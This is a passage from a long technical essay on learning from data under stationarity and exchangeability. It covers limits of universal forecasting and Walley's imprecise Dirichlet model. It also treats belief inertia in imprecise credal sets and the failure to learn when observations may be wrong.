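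*Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a short, complete proof for two outcomes, partly because Bailey's proof was hard to follow and Ryabko had only sketched his. The process runs in cycles that begin 0, 0, 1. After that, at each step, it starts a new cycle with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the next place in the current one. Every later even place holds a 1. An adversary fills in the later odd places one by one, each time checking what the forecaster would predict on first getting that far. If the forecaster is more likely than not to give a 1 a probability of at least 1/4, the adversary writes 0, which makes the true probability of a 1 equal to 0. Otherwise the adversary writes 1, which makes the true probability 1/2. With probability at least 1/8, the forecaster is then off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

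If there are finitely many possible outcomes and only the last few affect the next one, a forecaster can predict by counting what followed each sequence of recent outcomes. Györfi and colleagues show that with infinitely many possible outcomes, every forecasting rule fails on some stationary Markov chain, even though only the latest outcome affects the next.

If we require only that the average error tend to zero, a single predictor works for every stationary process with finitely many outcomes. Ryabko constructed one in 1988, and Morvai and Weiss describe another. After $n$ binary outcomes, their forecaster finds the longest block of the most recent outcomes, up to length $0.1\log_2 n$, that has occurred at least $\sqrt{n}$ times before. It then forecasts the frequency with which 1 followed that block. The average error tends to zero with probability one, and the probability of a large error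 at date $n$ also tends to zero.

This rule even succeeds at every late date if, for any margin of error, some fixed number of recent outcomes determines the true probability to within that margin. The war process generally does not meet this condition, because no fixed number of years always reaches back to the last war.

The guarantee provides little information about how quickly the forecaster learns in practice. The maximum block length is one outcome until $n$ reaches $2^{20}$, about a million, and the forecaster can't use blocks of ten until $n$ reaches $2^{100}$.

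Data compression provides more practical predictors. A forecaster's probabilities define a code in which more probable strings get shorter codewords. The expected length of this code exceeds that of the ideal code by the expected sum of the relative entropies between the true forecasts and the forecaster's. A code that compresses every stationary source at the best possible rate therefore forecasts well on average. Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, show that Prediction by Partial Matching, a compression method, also produces guesses that are right as often in the long run as those of someone who knows the process.

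A forecaster who can choose when to forecast can avoid the errors altogether. In one scheme that Morvai and Weiss review, the forecaster waits until the entire record up to the previous forecast has recurred, then averages the outcomes that came right after the earlier stopping points. These forecasts converge with probability one for every stationary ergodic binary process. But the forecast dates grow like a tower of exponents unless the process is almost perfectly predictable from its past. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. In another scheme, the forecaster waits only for the last $k$ outcomes to recur before making the $k$th forecast. The dates then grow no faster than about $2^k$ for binary data, but convergence is guaranteed only for a narrower class of processes.

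### Why there is no general rate

None of these results gives a sufficient number of observations, and no single number would be enough for every stationary process. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin a million times, writes down the results, and repeats that string forever, and we start observing at a random place in it. For any given string, this process is stationary and ergodic. An insider who knows the string can almost certainly find the place after 30 outcomes, and then forecasts perfectly. To anyone else, the first million outcomes look like tosses of a fair coin. Until the string starts to repeat, the probability that any forecasting rule gives for the next outcome differs from the insider's perfect forecast by 1/2, averaged over the possible strings. Because the string can be made longer, learning can be delayed for as long as we like.

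Ryabko and Ryabko's construction shows that stationarity rules out little about a finite record. Given any infinite sequence, however irregular, they build a stationary process that usually stays near the beginning of the sequence but sometimes follows it a very long way. From place $j$, the process moves to place $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$ and otherwise returns to the start. Multiplying these probabilities shows that it reproduces the first $n$ outcomes with probability at least about $0.6/n^2$. For 1,000 outcomes, this is about one in 1.6 million, whereas a fair coin produces any given string of that length with probability about one in $10^{301}$.

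To obtain a rate, we have to assume that the influence of the past fades at a known speed. Shalizi and Kontorovich use a coefficient $\beta(k)$, which measures how much, on average, knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least $k$ steps ahead. For the repeated string, $\beta(k)$ stays close to 1. In the war process with a known rule, the past matters only until the next war, so $\beta(k)$ is at most about $2^{-k}$ whatever the rule is.

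A technique due to Bin Yu turns such a bound into a sample size. If we cut 60,000 years into 30-year blocks and discard every other block, we can treat the remaining 1,000 blocks as independent, with an error of about one in a million in any probability. The frequencies of short strings therefore converge at a rate that holds for every rule. But the forecasts at record peaces do not improve, because we cannot learn an entry that has never come up, however fast the influence of the past fades.

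### Which parameter to learn

Jackson and colleagues require a sensible parameter to be learnable and sufficient for prediction, and the ergodic component can fail either test.

| Beliefs | Parameter | Learnable? | Sufficient for prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin of unknown bias | Bias | Yes | Yes |
| Alternation, random start | Ergodic component | Yes | No |
| Alternation, random start | First outcome | Yes | Yes |
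| War and economy | Rule for peaceful years | Only weakly | Yes |

Alternation between heads and tails with a random start has only one ergodic component, so knowing the component adds no information. But one toss determines every later toss, so the component leaves out something that matters for the far future. Al-Najjar and Shmaya address this with a finer decomposition based on the *tail* of the sequence, meaning the facts about it that do not depend on any finite number of outcomes. One such fact is whether heads fall on odd or even dates. With finitely many possible outcomes, the tail parameter is always sufficient for prediction, and for stationary beliefs it is weakly learnable.

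Jackson and colleagues prove that the tail parameter passes both tests fully if the agent's beliefs are *asymptotically mixing*. Roughly, this means that once the agent has seen enough outcomes, a few more hardly affect its forecasts for the distant future. Any other parameter that passes both tests is then equivalent to the tail parameter for forecasting distant events. The condition allows early outcomes to have lasting effects, but not arbitrarily late ones. The war example violates it, since the first twentieth year of peace, however late it comes, permanently changes the forecast for every later twentieth year. Stationarity is a different requirement. Certainty that one particular sequence will occur satisfies asymptotic mixing, but usually not stationarity.

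### Starting from a known point

An agent often knows something special about the starting date, for instance that a war has just ended. Al-Najjar and Shmaya extend their theorem to beliefs obtained by conditioning a stationary prior on any event with positive probability. Any event with probability zero under the stationary prior also has probability zero under these beliefs, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the conditioned forecasts merge with the unconditioned ones. The conditioned agent therefore learns to predict everything that the stationary agent learns to predict.

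The extension covers an observer from an earlier section, who put 1% credence in strict alternation beginning with heads and 99% in the uniform mixture of coins. Those credences are not stationary, because they make heads slightly more probable on the first toss than on the second. But the observer could have reached them by starting with a stationary prior, with about 98% credence in the coins and 2% in alternation with a random start, and learning only that the sequence is not THTH… The extension does not cover the agent who expects wars to continue forever with a frequency of zero, because every stationary prior gives that event probability zero and conditioning cannot raise it.

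## How fast intervals narrow under the imprecise Dirichlet model

Stationarity gives no general rate of learning, even to an agent with a single probability function. Under exchangeability, for one well-studied credal set, we can calculate before observing anything how wide the interval for the next outcome will be. We first need to say what it means for an agent with a credal set to consider order irrelevant.

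### Exchangeability for a credal set

The theory starts from *gambles*, which are payoffs that depend on the outcomes, such as a ticket that pays 1 if the first toss lands heads and 0 otherwise. A gamble's *lower prevision* is the highest price at which the agent would buy it (strictly, the supremum), and its *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. At prices in between, the agent is undecided. For a ticket like the one above, the two prices are the lower and upper probabilities of the event it pays on. If the agent's prices are consistent with one another, a gamble's lower prevision is its smallest expected payoff over the members of some credal set.

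De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, call a lower prevision $\underline P$ exchangeable if the agent is willing to swap any gamble $f$ for the same gamble with the positions permuted, $\pi f$. In symbols,

$$\underline P(\pi f - f)\ge 0$$

for every gamble $f$ and permutation $\pi$. For example, the agent must be willing to swap a ticket that pays 1 on HT for one that pays 1 on TH.

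Pricing the two tickets identically is not enough. Suppose a committee has two members, one certain of HT and the other certain of TH. Its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 1 for both strings, so its prices are symmetric. But one member expects the swap to lose 1, so the committee will not agree to it. De Cooman and Miranda's *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry* (2008) draws this distinction between having symmetric beliefs and believing that the process is symmetric. An agent with a single probability function must be indifferent between tickets with equal prices, so the two coincide, but an agent with a credal set can be undecided.

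The willingness to swap is equivalent to every member of the credal set being exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem carries over. Given a bias $\theta$, the expected payoff of any gamble on finitely many tosses is a polynomial in $\theta$. The HT ticket, for instance, is worth $\theta(1-\theta)$. De Cooman and colleagues prove that for an infinite exchangeable sequence there is exactly one coherent lower prevision $\underline R$ on these polynomials such that

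$$\underline P(f)=\underline R\big(E[f\mid\theta]\big)$$

for every such gamble. In effect, a set of priors over $\theta$ replaces the single mixing measure. For a finite sequence, the agent's prices are the same as for draws without replacement from an urn of unknown composition, with a lower prevision over the possible compositions.

The theorem places no restriction on the set of priors beyond coherence, so it does not guarantee that the agent's intervals will narrow.

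### The bag of marbles

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors for an agent with no prior information. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) considers someone drawing marbles from a closed bag without knowing what colours it contains. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and he asks for the probability that the next marble is red.

With a uniform prior over the possible lists of chances, the forecast depends on how the observer classifies colours. If the categories are "red" and "not red", the forecast is 2/8, or 0.25. With "red", "blue", "green" and "other", it is 2/10, or 0.20. If the observer distinguishes two shades of red and groups all other colours together, it is 3/9, or 0.33. Software documentation on R-universe reproduces these figures from Walley's paper. Bernard (2006) notes in the tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that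 ever finer classifications can push the uniform forecast as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

Walley therefore demands that inferences not depend on the classification. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Immediate prediction under exchangeability and representation insensitivity*, add that renaming the colours should not change them either. If both conditions hold, the agent's beliefs about the first draw must be vacuous.

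Suppose the agent gives every colour not yet drawn a lower probability of $c$. "Yellow or purple" is also a category not yet drawn, so its lower probability is $c$ too. But an agent who would pay $c$ for a ticket on yellow and $c$ for a ticket on purple should pay at least $2c$ for the pair, so $c\ge 2c$ and $c$ must be 0. Before the first draw, this applies to both "red" and "any colour but red", so red has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. A single probability function can't satisfy the two demands, because it can't give both "red" and "any colour but red" a probability of 0.

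### Walley's set of priors

A Dirichlet prior extends the beta prior to any finite number of outcomes, again with a positive weight for each outcome that acts like a number of imaginary past observations. If the weights add up to $s$ and an outcome's share of this total is $t$, the forecast for that outcome after $k$ occurrences in $n$ observations is

$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

The *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes $s$ and includes every Dirichlet prior with that total weight, however the weight is divided among the outcomes. The share $t$ can then be anything between 0 and 1, so the interval for the next outcome runs from

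$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s},$$

and its width is $s/(n+s)$. At the lower end, all $s$ imaginary observations went against the outcome, and at the upper end they all favoured it.

When we merge two colours, their weights add and the total remains $s$, so the intervals no longer depend on how we classify the colours. For the marbles, the interval for red with $s=2$ is 1/8 to 3/8, whether or not the observer distinguishes shades of red. A colour that has not come up has a lower probability of 0, as the argument about yellow and purple requires, and an upper probability of 1/4.

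The interval's width depends on the number of observations but not on their outcomes. It starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 after $s$ observations. With $s=2$, it reaches 0.01 after 198 observations. The sceptic and the optimist from the first section both have priors with a total weight of 9. Their shares for heads are 1/9 and 8/9, so their interval has width $7/(n+9)$. If their committee included every possible share for heads, the width would be $9/(n+9)$.

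### The interval and the bias

The following table uses $s=2$ for coin tosses. The last column gives the range of the standard deviation of the coin's bias across the priors in the set.

| Data | Interval for heads on the next toss | Width | Standard deviation of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.29 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.6986 to 0.7006 | 0.0020 | 0.014 |
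| 70,000 heads in 100,000 | 0.69999 to 0.70001 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 |

For large $n$, a hundred times as much data makes the interval about a hundred times narrower, but the posterior standard deviation of the bias only about ten times smaller. The interval's width measures how much the estimate still depends on the choice of prior. It falls like $1/n$ because each prior counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, which make up a smaller share of the total as real ones accumulate. The standard deviation measures how far the bias may be from the observed frequency, and falls only like $1/\sqrt n$ because of chance variation in the tosses.

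In the first section's simulated run, the committee's interval ended up excluding the true chance of heads. In Walley's model, the interval becomes more likely to exclude the true chance as tosses accumulate. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, the interval with $s=2$ contains 0.7 only when the number of heads is one of two values. The probability of that is about 50% after 10 tosses, 5.5% after 1,000 and 0.6% after 100,000.

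To make a statement about the bias $\theta$, we need its updated distributions. After six marbles, the interval for the probability of red on the next draw is 0.125 to 0.375, but Walley's 95% credible interval for the proportion of red is 0.003 to 0.659. Every updated distribution in the set gives at least 95% probability to that wider range.

For some questions about the bias, the lower and upper probabilities stay far apart even after a lot of data. In an example of Bernard's, an event has failed to occur in 100 observations. With $s=1$, the probability that it occurs on the next observation is between 0 and 0.0099, but the probability that its chance is above 0.001 is between 0 and 0.905. The priors in the set range from one that puts almost all its weight on chances near zero to one that adds one imaginary occurrence. If the chance were 0.001, we would usually see no occurrences in 100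 observations, so the data do little to narrow the second interval.

### Choosing the total weight

If $s$ is close to 0, the forecasts are close to the observed frequencies, and after a single draw of red the observer is almost certain that the next marble will be red. If $s$ is very large, the interval still covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 after many observations. Walley suggested setting $s$ between 1 and 2.

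One reason is that the set should cover the priors other statisticians have proposed for an agent without information. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists their total weights for $d$ possible outcomes as 0 for Haldane's prior, 1 for Perks's, $d/2$ for Jeffreys's and $d$ for the uniform prior. For a coin, none of these exceeds 2. The intervals for smaller values of $s$ lie inside those for larger ones, so $s=2$ covers the forecasts from all four priors. Laplace's rule gives the midpoint of the $s=2$ interval.

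Covering the uniform prior would require $s$ to grow with the number of categories, and the interval would again depend on the classification. Bernard thinks the uniform and Jeffreys priors need not be covered when there are many categories, because they give unreasonable answers there. He finds some support for $s=2$ in such cases, but considers the question open.

Conventional significance tests provide another reason. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and we want to test whether its chance of success is above 1/2. The usual test computes the probability of a result at least this favourable if the chance were exactly 1/2. This probability is 56/1,024 if the experimenter planned to run ten trials, and 20/1,024 if the plan was to stop at the second failure. Bernard shows that other stopping plans, and other conventions for counting results equal to the observed one, give values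 from 11/1,024 to 56/1,024. These limits are exactly the lower and upper probabilities that the chance is at most 1/2 when $s=1$.

Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, seeks inferences that depend only on the observed data but rarely mislead, whatever the true parameter. One way to get them is to use a large enough set of priors. Bernard reports that $s=1$ makes the set large enough for one-sided hypotheses about a chance, under a broad class of stopping rules, and considers this a strong argument that $s$ should be at least 1.

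### Objections to a fixed weight

These arguments leave some freedom in choosing $s$, which directly affects the interval's width. After six marbles, the interval for red is 0.125 to 0.375 with $s=2$ but 0.143 to 0.286 with $s=1$. Cattaneo's *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* examines the common claim that methods like Walley's are more robust than conventional Bayesian ones. An agent who adopts $s=2$ has still picked exact numbers, since $s$ fixes both ends of every interval.

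The choice of $s$ matters to an agent who must act after six draws, but its effect shrinks as data accumulate. After 1,000 observations, the widths for $s=1$ and $s=2$ are about 0.001 and 0.002. The model's extension to real-valued measurements replaces a single Dirichlet process with a set of them. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) proves that the effect of prior ignorance vanishes there too as data accumulate, but acknowledges that the modeller still has to choose a parameter.

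The objection is more serious when the agent has prior information. Suppose an engineer expects a component to fail in between 1% and 5% of tests, and sets $s=2$. After 20 tests without a failure, the engineer's interval is 0.09% to 0.45%. This is a large revision from weak evidence, since a component with a 3% chance of failure would pass 20 tests in a row more than half the time. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds the same fault in a reliability problem and concludes that $s=2$ makes the agent learn too fast when the data contain no failures.

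The paper's remedy is to let $s$ vary between two bounds. If the engineer allows any value from 2 to 100, the interval after 20 tests without a failure is 0.09% to 4.2%, which still includes most of the original range. The width now also depends on whether the data agree with the prior information. One failure in 20 tests gives an interval of 1.7% to 5%, while ten failures give 9% to 46%. With $s$ fixed at 2, the interval after ten failures would have been 45.5% to 45.9%, and its width would not have shown that the data conflicted with the prior information.

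A fixed $s$ also gives the oldest observation as much influence as the newest. If an agent instead discounts old data at a constant rate, its interval eventually stops narrowing.

De Cooman and colleagues give an argument for keeping the weight constant. They consider forecasters who calculate the lower probability of a colour as $k/(n+s_n)$, where $s_n$ may change with the number of draws. Apart from forecasters who never learn, only those with a constant $s_n$ can always ignore observations of colours that have been ruled out. Suppose the agent learns that the seventh marble is either red or green. If $s_n$ is constant, the agent can ignore the three blue marbles and forecast from the other three, one of which is red. With $s=2$, the interval for red becomes 1/5 to 3/5, wider than before because fewer observations are relevant.

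### The bound on prior weight

Vacuous forecasts are compatible with exchangeability and with both requirements about classification, but an agent who makes them learns nothing from any number of draws. De Cooman and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to learn must take a "leap of faith" and assume something more. In Walley's model, the extra assumption is that the same $s$ bounds the weight of every prior in the set.

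The interval still narrows if the Dirichlet priors in the set have different total weights, as long as none exceeds $S$. All their forecasts then lie between $k/(n+S)$ and $(k+S)/(n+S)$, so the width is at most $S/(n+S)$. If the weights have no upper bound and the shares are unrestricted, the set always contains priors that the data have hardly affected, and the interval never narrows. Noisy observations can also prevent narrowing, even when the weights are bounded.

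Exchangeability also limits how fast the intervals can narrow. If every member of the credal set gives positive probability to every finite string, $s_n$ cannot fall as data accumulate. A constant $s$ therefore gives the fastest narrowing after a given first step. If an agent in this family still has vacuous beliefs after the first draw, its beliefs will stay vacuous however many more draws it sees.

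We can also express the bound as a belief about the tosses themselves. For a prior with total weight $s$ and share $t$, the probability that the first two tosses of a coin differ is

$$\frac{2s\,t(1-t)}{s+1},$$

which is at most 1/3 when $s=2$. So before any tosses, the agent has vacuous beliefs about how the first will land, but is already at least 2/3 confident that the second will match it. This is why Walley's set represents only near-ignorance. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) makes the same point about products of two chances, whose upper expectation is below the 1/4 that a completely vacuous set would allow. With $s=100$, the agent's lower probability of a match is only 0.505, and the interval for the next toss is still 0.5 wide after 100 tosses.

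## Why some credal sets never narrow

Walley's intervals narrow because all the priors in his set have the same total weight. If an agent admits every beta prior, with no limit on its weight, the interval for the probability of heads on the next toss runs from 0 to 1 before any tosses and still does after a million. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Even with bounded weights, errors of observation can cause it, and so can a credal set whose members treat the tosses differently from one another.

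### Priors of unlimited weight

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads. A beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ now gives heads on the next toss a probability of

$$\frac{500+a}{1000+a+b}.$$

With $a=7{,}600$ and $b=400$, the forecast is 8,100/9,000, or 0.9. Increasing $a$ brings the forecast as close to 1 as we like, and increasing $b$ brings it as close to 0 as we like. The same is true after any other data, so every number strictly between 0 and 1 is the forecast of some member of the set.

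Each member's forecast responds to the tosses. The member with parameters 7,600 and 400 starts with a forecast of 0.95, and if half the tosses keep landing heads, its forecast comes within 0.01 of 1/2 after 352,000 tosses. For other members, this takes a thousand times as many. The forecasts of any two members eventually merge, but no number of tosses is enough to bring all the members' forecasts within a given margin of each other. The theorem of Schervish and Seidenfeld from the first section excludes this case by requiring the credal set to have finitely many extreme points.

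The members that keep the interval wide predicted the data very badly. The prior with parameters 7,600 and 400 gave exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability below one in $10^{281}$, while the uniform prior gave it 1/1,001. Bayes' rule updates each member separately and removes only those that gave the data probability zero, so these badly predicting members stay in the set.

Excluding priors with extreme initial forecasts does not solve the problem. Joyce mentions, without endorsing it, a proposal to admit only priors that have full support and initial forecasts within a narrower range, say between 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that the later interval would still contain the whole initial interval. For example, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with an initial forecast of 0.895 and a total weight of 78,000 gives a forecast of 0.89. Evidence can even widen the interval. If 950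 of the 1,000 tosses land heads, priors with very little weight give forecasts of nearly 0.95, and the interval grows from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.95).

Vallinder also suggests that learning becomes possible if neither parameter of any prior is more than $m$ times the other. This cannot be right, because with $m=9$ the condition only requires the initial forecast to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which is insufficient by his own theorem. The total weight $a+b$ needs a limit instead, as Bradley (2022) points out in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*. He calls priors with a large total weight stubborn, and setting a maximum weight restores the narrowing intervals of Walley's model.

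### From one coin to nearly every belief

Joyce recommends credal sets because a precise credence often goes beyond the evidence, as the uniform forecasts about Walley's marbles did. Vallinder argues that anyone who takes this motive seriously is committed to inertia in nearly all beliefs. His argument has three premises:

1. A rational agent's credal set contains all the probability functions that are compatible with the agent's evidence, and no others.
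2. Which functions are compatible with a given body of evidence is an objective matter.
3. Before any evidence, the only constraints on these functions are to follow known chances and the opinions of known experts, to infer chances from known physical symmetries, and perhaps to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that could be true or false.

The constraints in the third premise are all conditional, except the last. They settle what to think about a proposition $A$ given that its chance is $x$, but not how to spread credence over the values of $x$. A member's credence in $A$ is

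$$c(A)=\int_0^1 x\,f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the member's density over the possible chances. Since no evidence has yet ruled out any density, $c(A)$ can take any value, and the agent starts with an interval from 0 to 1 for every proposition that is neither logically true nor logically false.

The agent could narrow this interval by learning the chance of $A$, but as the coin example shows, an agent who has ruled out no priors cannot learn a chance from observed frequencies. Inferring the chance from the coin's symmetrical shape requires confidence that other things, such as the time of day, make no difference, and the agent's interval for that proposition also runs from 0 to 1. The same is true of the claim that a particular person is an expert, so the agent cannot learn the chance by deferring to one. Vallinder concludes that the interval for $A$ stays as wide as possible unless the evidence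 logically entails $A$ or its negation.

A few comparisons still hold across the whole set. For instance, every member assigns a higher probability to four heads in a row than to five. Vallinder gives the example of whether his friend Jakob will have an extremely hot curry tonight. He knows Jakob's tastes and has eaten the dish with him a few times in the past year, so a credence of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high. But an agent who accepts the three premises cannot rule out either value.

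Joyce accepts inertia for the coin. In the passage Vallinder quotes, he says that learning requires prior views about how data should change one's beliefs, and that someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias has none. The previous section's arithmetic supports him. The agent's lower probability that the first two tosses match was 2/3 with a total weight of 2, but only 0.505 with a weight of 100. With no limit on the weight, it is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. An agent this unsure that one toss resembles another has little reason to forecast from observed frequencies.

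### Replies to the argument

The conclusion is much harder to accept for beliefs in general, so most replies reject one of the premises. Vallinder himself suggests weakening the first premise, so that an agent must include only compatible functions but need not include all of them. Cautious agents could then choose larger sets than bold ones. However, the choice becomes largely subjective, and a Bayesian with a single prior can defend that prior as a subjective choice too.

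Bradley distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about how two propositions are related should have vacuous beliefs and not expect to learn about one from the other. Their credal set includes functions that become nearly certain of tails after seeing one head. Someone who knows that the propositions describe tosses of the same coin can exclude such functions and set a maximum weight. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart object that any particular maximum is arbitrary, and the credal set was supposed to avoid arbitrary choices.

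Bradley answers that the maximum weight $S$ can express how much epistemic risk the agent is willing to take. For instance, an agent might insist that after ten heads in ten tosses, the lower probability of another head be at least 1/2. That lower probability is $10/(10+S)$, so $S$ can be at most 10. This gives $S$ a meaning, but it lets the agent's temperament shape the set, and Vallinder's first premise allows only evidence to do that.

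In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) applies the demand that credences match the evidence more literally. An agent with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it, not even an interval from 0 to 1, so there is no credal set that could fail to narrow. But it is unclear which credal set the agent should adopt after observing a thousand tosses. Lyon acknowledges that the matching principle needs further clarification.

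The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes from cases like these that nobody should have an interval from 0 to 1. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that those who want beliefs to reflect only evidence cannot accept this conclusion, because the evidence doesn't determine how far from 0 and 1 the interval should stop. The paper adds that an agent whose upper probability for heads on each toss is slightly below 1 must consider a very long run of heads improbable, despite having no evidence against it. This holds if every member of the credal set treats the tosses as independent. With an upper probability of 0.99 for each toss, 1,000 heads in a row would then have a probability of at most about 0.00004. Without independence, however, a member with 99% credence that the coin always lands heads would give the run a probability of at least 0.99. The paper favours replacing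 the theory with one developed by Henry Kyburg.

Another option is to change the update rule. Vallinder discusses a rule that discards any member that gave the new evidence a probability below some threshold, but the result depends on how the evidence arrives. With a threshold of 1%, an agent who watches 1,000 tosses one at a time keeps the prior with parameters 7,600 and 400, because it never gives tails less than about 4%, whereas an agent who learns only the total of 500 heads discards it. If the agent learns all at once the exact order of ten tosses, five of them heads, no member survives, because no exchangeable probability function gives that string more than 1/1,024.

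We can avoid both problems by comparing the probability each member assigned to all the data with the probability the best member assigned. If we discard members that assigned less than a thousandth of the best member's probability, the interval after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 0.44 to 0.56, and it keeps narrowing roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. Vallinder objects to thresholds in general because discarding a member that is still logically possible goes beyond the evidence. He is more hopeful about keeping every member and giving each a weight that changes with the evidence, so that an agent can learn even while the interval stays the same.

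### Observations that may be wrong

Fixing the total weight prevents inertia only if the agent observes the outcomes without error. In *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues found that any imperfection in the observations, however small, prevents an agent who starts near-ignorant from learning. In a longer 2009 paper, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, they prove a more general theorem and illustrate it with a medical test.

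An unknown proportion $\theta$ of a population has a disease, and we want the probability that the next person is ill. The test gives the wrong result for 1% of healthy people and 1% of ill people, and we know these error rates. If $k$ of $n$ people test positive, the likelihood of the results is

$$L(\theta)=(0.01+0.98\,\theta)^k\,(0.99-0.98\,\theta)^{n-k}.$$

With a perfect test, a single positive result would make the likelihood zero at $\theta=0$, and a single negative result would make it zero at $\theta=1$. With the imperfect test, $L(0)=0.01^k\times0.99^{n-k}$, which is tiny but positive, because all $k$ positive results could be false.

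The imprecise Dirichlet model contains priors concentrated as closely as we like around $\theta=0$. If the likelihood at $\theta=0$ is positive, then under a sufficiently concentrated prior every positive result is almost certainly an error, and the probability that the next person is ill stays near 0. Likewise, under priors concentrated closely enough around $\theta=1$, negative results are almost certainly errors and the probability stays near 1. The interval for the probability that the next person is ill therefore still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of tests.

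The theorem covers every near-ignorance set. If a quantity that depends continuously on $\theta$ has a vacuous expectation before the data are observed, and the likelihood is continuous and never zero, the expectation remains vacuous afterwards. Measurements with normally distributed errors also have such a likelihood.

In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the upper probability of an outcome falls below 1 only after an observation that the outcome could not have produced. Suppose a medical test never gives false alarms but misses 1% of ill people. If five of ten people test positive, the interval for the probability that the next person is ill is about 0.42 to 1 with $s=2$. The lower bound rises because the positive results prove that some people are ill, but the upper bound stays at 1 because an ill person can also test negative.

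The priors that cause the inertia are extremely lopsided. The table again uses $s=2$ and assumes that half the tests were positive. It shows how low the prior probability of illness in the first person must have been for the next person's probability of illness, after those tests, to be only 1%.

| Error rate of the test | 10 people tested | 100 people tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in $2\times10^{23}$ |
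| 1% | 1 in 380 million | 1 in $2\times10^{71}$ |
| 1 in a million | 1 in $4\times10^{28}$ | 1 in $10^{271}$ |

A better test or a larger sample requires a more lopsided prior, but the set always contains one.

The 2009 paper considers excluding such priors and reports preliminary experiments in which doing so made learning possible. Even a very weak restriction has this effect. Suppose we admit only priors whose initial probability of illness is between one in a billion and one minus one in a billion. With a 1% error rate and half the tests positive, the interval for the next person is still about 0.004 to 0.996 after ten tests, but about 0.49 to 0.51 after 100. A perfect test would have given almost the same interval.

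However, this restriction makes the agent's beliefs depend on how we classify the outcomes, for the same reason as with the yellow and purple marbles. If every category needed a lower probability of at least 1%, no probability function could meet the requirement with more than 100 categories. The limit's size is also arbitrary, and the paper identifies justifying it as the main difficulty.

Forecasting the test result instead of the person's health does not avoid the problem. The chance of a positive result must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and the agent's interval for the next result still covers that whole range. Ignoring this constraint, applying Walley's model directly to the test results and then correcting for the error rates can produce a negative probability. If none of 100 people tests positive, the lower probability of a positive result is 0, and the corrected lower probability of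 illness is $(0-0.01)/0.98$, or about −0.01.

Users of Walley's model usually treat their observations as perfect. This often gives useful results, and the 2009 paper leaves open why. One possible explanation is that users are excluding the most lopsided priors without knowing it. In the calculations above, treating the test as perfect gives nearly the same interval as modelling its errors and excluding those priors.

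### A symmetrical set of asymmetrical members

Now suppose an agent sees every toss perfectly but thinks each toss may use a different coin. Each coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent has no idea how the chances vary. The credal set contains a member for every sequence of chances $p_1,p_2,p_3,\dots$ in this range, and each member treats the tosses as independent.

Permuting the tosses leaves the credal set unchanged, because the set already contains the permuted sequences of chances. The agent therefore gives HT and TH the same lower probability, 0.16, and upper probability, 0.36. But most members of the set are not exchangeable. For example, the one with $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.4$ gives HT a probability of 0.36 and TH 0.16. The agent would therefore need a payment of 0.20 to swap a ticket that pays 1 on HT for one that pays 1 on TH. By the standard of de Cooman and colleagues,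 the agent does not judge the tosses exchangeable.

After any number of tosses, the interval for the next one is still 0.4 to 0.6, because the forecast of each member of the credal set for toss $n+1$ is $p_{n+1}$, whatever came before. The agent would learn nothing about the next coin even from a million tosses with exactly half heads.

Discarding members that predicted badly would not help here. The members that gave the observed sequence the highest probability are those with $p_i=0.6$ on every toss that landed heads and $p_i=0.4$ on every toss that landed tails. Their chances of heads on the next toss still cover the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. The same difficulty arises for an agent with vacuous beliefs, whose credal set includes probability functions that were certain of everything that has happened so far but disagree about what comes next.

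This agent has symmetric beliefs without believing that the process is symmetric, the distinction that de Cooman and Miranda drew. Bradley calls the symmetry of the set *weak invariance* and the symmetry of each member *strong invariance*. He thinks weak invariance is appropriate when we merely have no reason to distinguish the tosses, and strong invariance when we know that they are alike. In *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry* (2010), Larry Epstein and Kyoungwon Seo argue that for an agent with a single prior, exchangeability amounts to complete confidence that the experiments are identical, which scarce evidence cannot justify. They therefore extend de Finetti's theorem to agents who have sets of priors and lack this confidence.

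Weak invariance is the more modest assumption, but it does not make past tosses evidence about future ones. In its most demanding form, it applies to every rule that replaces complete histories with others, including rules that turn different histories into the same one. The only coherent credal set is then the vacuous one, and an agent who holds it never learns. If the rules may only swap histories, an agent could also be certain that the tosses are those of a fair coin, but that agent never learns either.

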